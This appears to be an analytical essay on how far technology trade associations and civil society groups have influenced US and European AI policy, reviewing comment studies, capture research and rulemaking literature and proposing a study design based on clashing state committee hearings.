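In January 2025 President Trump called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments from 6 February to 15 March and published 10,068 of them, more than 60 times as many as it had received on AI in 2016.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the comments closely, six of them from industry associations, and used a language model to sort the whole collection. Among these 45, companies and associations mostly wanted voluntary standards scaled to risk and federal law that would override state laws. BSA, for example, asked for one "harmonized, flexible, and workable standard". The associations' views were closer to those of established technology companies than to those of venture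 capital firms, which wanted the least regulation. Rights groups and academics asked for audits for bias, ways for people to challenge harmful decisions, and public scrutiny of the AI systems that governments buy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spoke well of the states' efforts to legislate.

The contrast is believable, but the civil society side is based on few documents. Of the 45 responses, 34 came from companies, investors and industry associations. The other 11 include three from university associations and two from professional bodies for engineers and computer scientists. Only about four are from rights or AI safety groups, and none is from a union or a consumer organisation. Civil society was also less united than the summary suggests, so a government could satisfy one group and disappoint another. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association,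 the Center for AI Policy wanted legislation aimed at large models that could threaten national security, while the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted standards that also covered present harms such as discrimination.

The full collection's categories are less useful for comparing associations with civil society, because the model had instructions to file "all trade associations or councils" under Civil Society, whatever industry they represented.

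| Group in the study | Comments | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 | 16 named companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft |
| Small Tech | 249 | Other technology companies and venture capital firms |
| Civil Society | 9,318 | Individuals, non-profits, academics, media, think tanks, governments, large companies outside technology, and all trade associations |
| Discarded | 485 | Comments the model judged unserious, off-topic or too vague |

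BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce therefore count as civil society, alongside the groups that opposed them. When the model put a non-profit made up of technology companies under Big Tech, the researchers moved it to Civil Society by hand. Including the associations probably changed the overall results for Civil Society very little. Even if 300 of the group's 9,318 comments came from trade associations, they would be about 3% of the total, and individuals probably wrote most of the rest. The bigger problem is that the charts don't show the associations separately, so readers cannot tell whether they agreed with the companies that fund them. The line for Civil Society mostly shows what individuals thought. The model also attached a separate "Trade Group" label where it applied, and the researchers published their data, so someone else could separate out the associations and repeat the comparison.

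The opinion labels are also rough. The model assigned each comment up to two of six outlooks, such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". In a trial, it agreed with a second model on about 85% of these labels, but two models can make the same mistake. The model was told to class comments that stressed American leadership in international competition as "National Security Hawk". The government had asked how to promote American leadership, so respondents had a reason to use that language whatever their views.

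Carvão and his colleagues finished their paper before the White House published the plan in July 2025. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments with the finished plan using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. Individuals wrote mainly about how AI was affecting their lives, while other respondents wrote more about developing it. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less.

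This is a very loose measure of preference attainment, because two documents can cover the same topic and take opposite positions. A chipmaker that opposes export controls and a lab that wants stricter ones would both be counted as writing about security. A plan for developing AI would also share vocabulary with AI companies in any case. The results on specific requests were more mixed. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, which is much less than the federal preemption of state AI laws that associations wanted. It also backed government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks, which some AI safety groups had wanted, but so had Anthropic.

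The main reason to doubt that the comments shaped the plan is that the president had already chosen its direction. His January order came before the consultation opened, and while it was open Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Companies and associations mostly asked for more of what the administration had announced, while civil society groups mostly asked it to reverse course. Officials would probably have sided with industry even if no association had written to them. Any influence industry had would have come earlier, through the people who advised the campaign and joined the administration.

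The number of comments on each side is also a poor measure of public opinion. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents depended heavily on how each government had publicised its request. In Australia, the study counted 36% of responses from individuals, 24% from firms and 14% from non-profits.

### What studies of AI and capture have measured

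In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture AI policy in the United States. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were involved and what methods those companies used. The experts worried most about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

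| Channel of influence | Experts who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over research) | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The numbers are counts of experts, so they show which channels experts think of first. Fifteen people can name agenda-setting without any of them knowing how far it changed a law. Agenda-setting is still a plausible answer, given how early associations began supplying governments with principles. The interviews also predate most of the recent growth in lobbying, the AI industry's super PACs and the campaign for a moratorium on state laws. A similar panel today might well put advocacy or election money first.

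A lack of regulation is weak evidence of capture, because Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects. A Cato Institute review of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a book by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, reports that groups defending current policy usually have an easy time and often need not mobilise at all. Policymakers have little time and fear the losses from a change more than they value the gains. Technology associations had this advantage when they opposed new federal duties on AI developers. They lost it when they asked Congress to override state laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against them. The associations had much the same money and members in both contests, so defending current policy probably explains more of the difference in outcome than their resources do.

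Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, catalogued 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, drawing on earlier research and news reports. They then read 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers breaches and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments they found most often in defence of the industry, all of which technology associations have used, were that regulation stifles innovation, that there is too much red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

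The catalogue is useful as a list of things to look for. But the researchers state that they do "not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and 249 instances in 100 articles could not show it. Journalists write about conflict and misconduct more than about routine consultations, so a sample of news articles will overrepresent both. The researchers are less careful in the summary, where they call the extent of capture an emergency. They also apply the concept too broadly. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may be breaking the law, but it has not necessarily captured the people who enforce it.

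In their introduction, Birhane and colleagues cite the dilution of the EU's Code of Practice and the delay of Britain's AI bill, both of which had plausible explanations besides lobbying. They also say that President Trump signed an order "banning state-level AI regulations", which overstates what the order did. Industry may have contributed to all three events, but a news article that mentions lobbying alongside an event does not establish that the lobbying contributed to it.

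### What research on other American rules has found

Political scientists have studied lobbying on federal rules for decades, with far more cases than there are in AI policy. When a US agency invites comments on a proposed rule, it must consider them and answer the significant ones in the final version, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains. Researchers can therefore compare the texts from before and after the comments, which they cannot do for the AI Action Plan.

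Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence over the final texts. Later work with more data found that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced groups, especially businesses, do better, according to a review by Tran and colleagues. David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2012 that coalitions were influential when their members agreed on a position and could supply technical information.

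Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, looked at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews draft rules. Across more than 1,500 regulations, lobbying was correlated with changes to the rule, especially when different kinds of groups wanted the same thing. Changes were also more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This is the most direct general evidence that officials follow business more than civil society, but it is still a correlation. Business groups may be better at choosing rules that officials are already willing to alter, although the study's statistical model tries to correct for such selection.

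Other studies suggest that business does not have a simple advantage. The Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) describes political scientist Maraam Dwidar's study of joint comments on nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured coalitions of different kinds of organisation over those that business dominated. Coalitions did better when they were larger and richer, and when the public was paying little attention. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) found that policymakers respond to the overall line-up on each side of a dispute, not to the resources of individual lobbying groups.

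These findings fit the AI cases fairly well. Technology associations did badly on the moratorium, which united a very mixed opposition, and better on definitions and start dates in state bills, which few voters follow. The groups that signed the 2024 joint letter to Colorado's governor came from several industries, but they all represented business, so they only slightly resembled the mixed coalitions that Dwidar found agencies preferred.

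An agency may discuss a comment at length and still ignore its advice. Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. He separated each rule's binding text from its preamble, in which the agency explains itself, and tracked changes to the binding text with software that compares meanings. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court. Levin (2025) notes that about a decade ago the Supreme Court first described answering comments as a procedural duty under the law on rulemaking, which gives agencies another reason to mention the comments most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

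Counting how often officials cite associations would therefore exaggerate the associations' influence. Love's figure is not a failure rate either, because a group that liked the proposal wants the text to stay as it is, and one that spoke to officials before the proposal came out may already have got its change. Research on seven agencies has found that such early, unrecorded conversations sometimes change a rule's content.

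In the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro studied rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. This is a little higher than Love's one-third, but the figures may not conflict because Shapiro counted issues and Love counted citations. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change policy. Agencies answered arguments about a rule's legal basis in much more detail than other comments but rarely changed policy because of them. Trade associations' comments on AI rely more on legal sources than companies' do, so they may get detailed replies but few policy changes, at least until someone sues.

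### Which channels can each side use?

Industry's clearest advantage over civil society is that it gets more meetings with policymakers. Companies and trade associations held most of the AI meetings that members of the European Parliament declared, though a consumer federation also met them often. This advantage probably matters most before a proposal is written, because a group that first hears about the proposal on publication has to persuade officials to abandon something they have already defended to their colleagues.

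Civil society groups and universities cite more research in their comments than companies or trade associations do, but only developers know how their unreleased models behave, and they can choose what to disclose. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this makes it risky to wait for firm evidence before regulating. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more research to delay rules. They also show that it can be hard to tell independent experts from those with a stake in the outcome. Seventeen researchers called in a 2024 article for AI policy to rest on a high standard of evidence, and five of them, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose.

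Casper and colleagues accept that many people who make this argument have no such ties. They propose that governments start with rules that produce evidence, such as a duty to report safety incidents, which would give consumer groups facts that only developers now have. Trade associations that call for evidence-based policy while opposing such duties are asking for evidence that others will find hard to provide.

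Public opinion mostly favours civil society. In one British survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72% of respondents wanted stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. But industry's views get more press coverage. Birhane and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 67% of the New York Times' quotations on AI came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society.

Mass comment campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules, and the thousands of individuals who wrote to the White House in 2025 seem to have had little effect on the plan. In *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord took a random sample of rules and judged by hand whether each lobbying coalition got the outcome it wanted. The project's *Conclusion* reports that public pressure works mainly by drawing in members of Congress, because coalitions with more members on their side were more likely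 to win. A controversial subject may attract both campaigners and members of Congress, so the campaigns may not be what draws the members in. Still, child-safety groups have succeeded on AI in this way, by reaching legislators and governors whom parents can vote out.

Litigation favours groups that want to stop a rule. A company or association can sue to block a state AI law, as NetChoice has done with online safety laws and xAI did in Colorado, but a consumer group generally cannot sue a legislature for failing to pass one. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) reports that organised interests submit very long comments that seem meant for "packing the record" for later lawsuits, while individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information. An association might therefore write a comment mainly for a judge and not mind if the agency ignores it.

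Courts are more useful to civil society groups when a government removes protections. To repeal rules faster, the Trump administration has used an exception to the comment procedure for cases with "good cause". This denies the groups a chance to comment but may give them grounds to sue. The exception has mattered little for AI so far because federal agencies have few AI rules to repeal.

### How could researchers separate influence from agreement?

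American state legislatures offer the best material for answering this question, because they consider hundreds of AI bills a year and publish successive versions of each. Researchers could take every AI bill that reached a committee hearing over several years and use the written testimony to list the clauses that associations and civil society groups wanted worded differently from each other. They would have to include requests that legislators refused, which campaigners usually leave out when they compare lobbying papers with EU proposals. Coders who did not know which group had made each request would then judge which side, if either, the next version of the bill had moved towards.

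This would measure preference attainment more fairly than existing studies, but it would not reveal influence, because associations may put most effort into bills whose sponsors are already inclined to compromise. Researchers need something that changes how much an association lobbies without changing what legislators think, and clashes between committee hearings might do this. Each of CCIA's regional managers covers several states, so when two committees in a region hold AI hearings on the same day, at least one bill probably gets less of the manager's attention. Committees seldom check each other's calendars, so the clash should have little to do with legislators' views on AI.

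Researchers would compare clauses in bills with clashing hearings to clauses in bills without them, whether or not the manager attended. Comparing the hearings she attended with those she missed would bias the result, because she would choose the hearing where she expected to achieve more. Researchers would repeat the comparison for national civil society groups that also have small state teams.

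| What researchers would check | If the association has influence | If legislators already agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bills whose hearings clashed | Text moves towards the association less often | Text moves as often as in other bills |
| Sponsors' drafts from before any contact | Often far from the association's request | Already close to it |
| Clauses the association did not mention | Little movement towards industry's usual position | Similar movement |

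The study would need to be large. Suppose a disputed clause moved towards the association's position in 45% of bills when its manager was free and in 30% when she was not. Researchers would need about 160 bills in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private companies' AI, and many never had a hearing, so researchers would have to combine several years and several associations. If the true difference were only five percentage points, they would need nearly 1,400 bills in each group, so they could easily miss a modest influence.

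The design would also miss some kinds of influence. It covers lobbying around hearings, so it would not detect a private dinner, a campaign donation or an association talking a legislator out of introducing a bill. The estimate would also be too low if legislators copied from other states. If CCIA persuaded Connecticut to narrow a definition and Vermont then adopted the narrower version, Vermont's bill would appear to have changed without CCIA's help.

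The EU and Britain pass too few AI laws for a study of this kind, so researchers there depend on documents. They would need the drafts written before officials met any lobbyists, every later draft, and the emails and meeting notes in between. A clause that first appeared after a meeting, in wording only one visitor had suggested, would be much better evidence than a resemblance between two published texts. Freedom of information requests have uncovered some of these documents for the AI Act, and researchers in Britain would have to make similar requests for the notes of each meeting.
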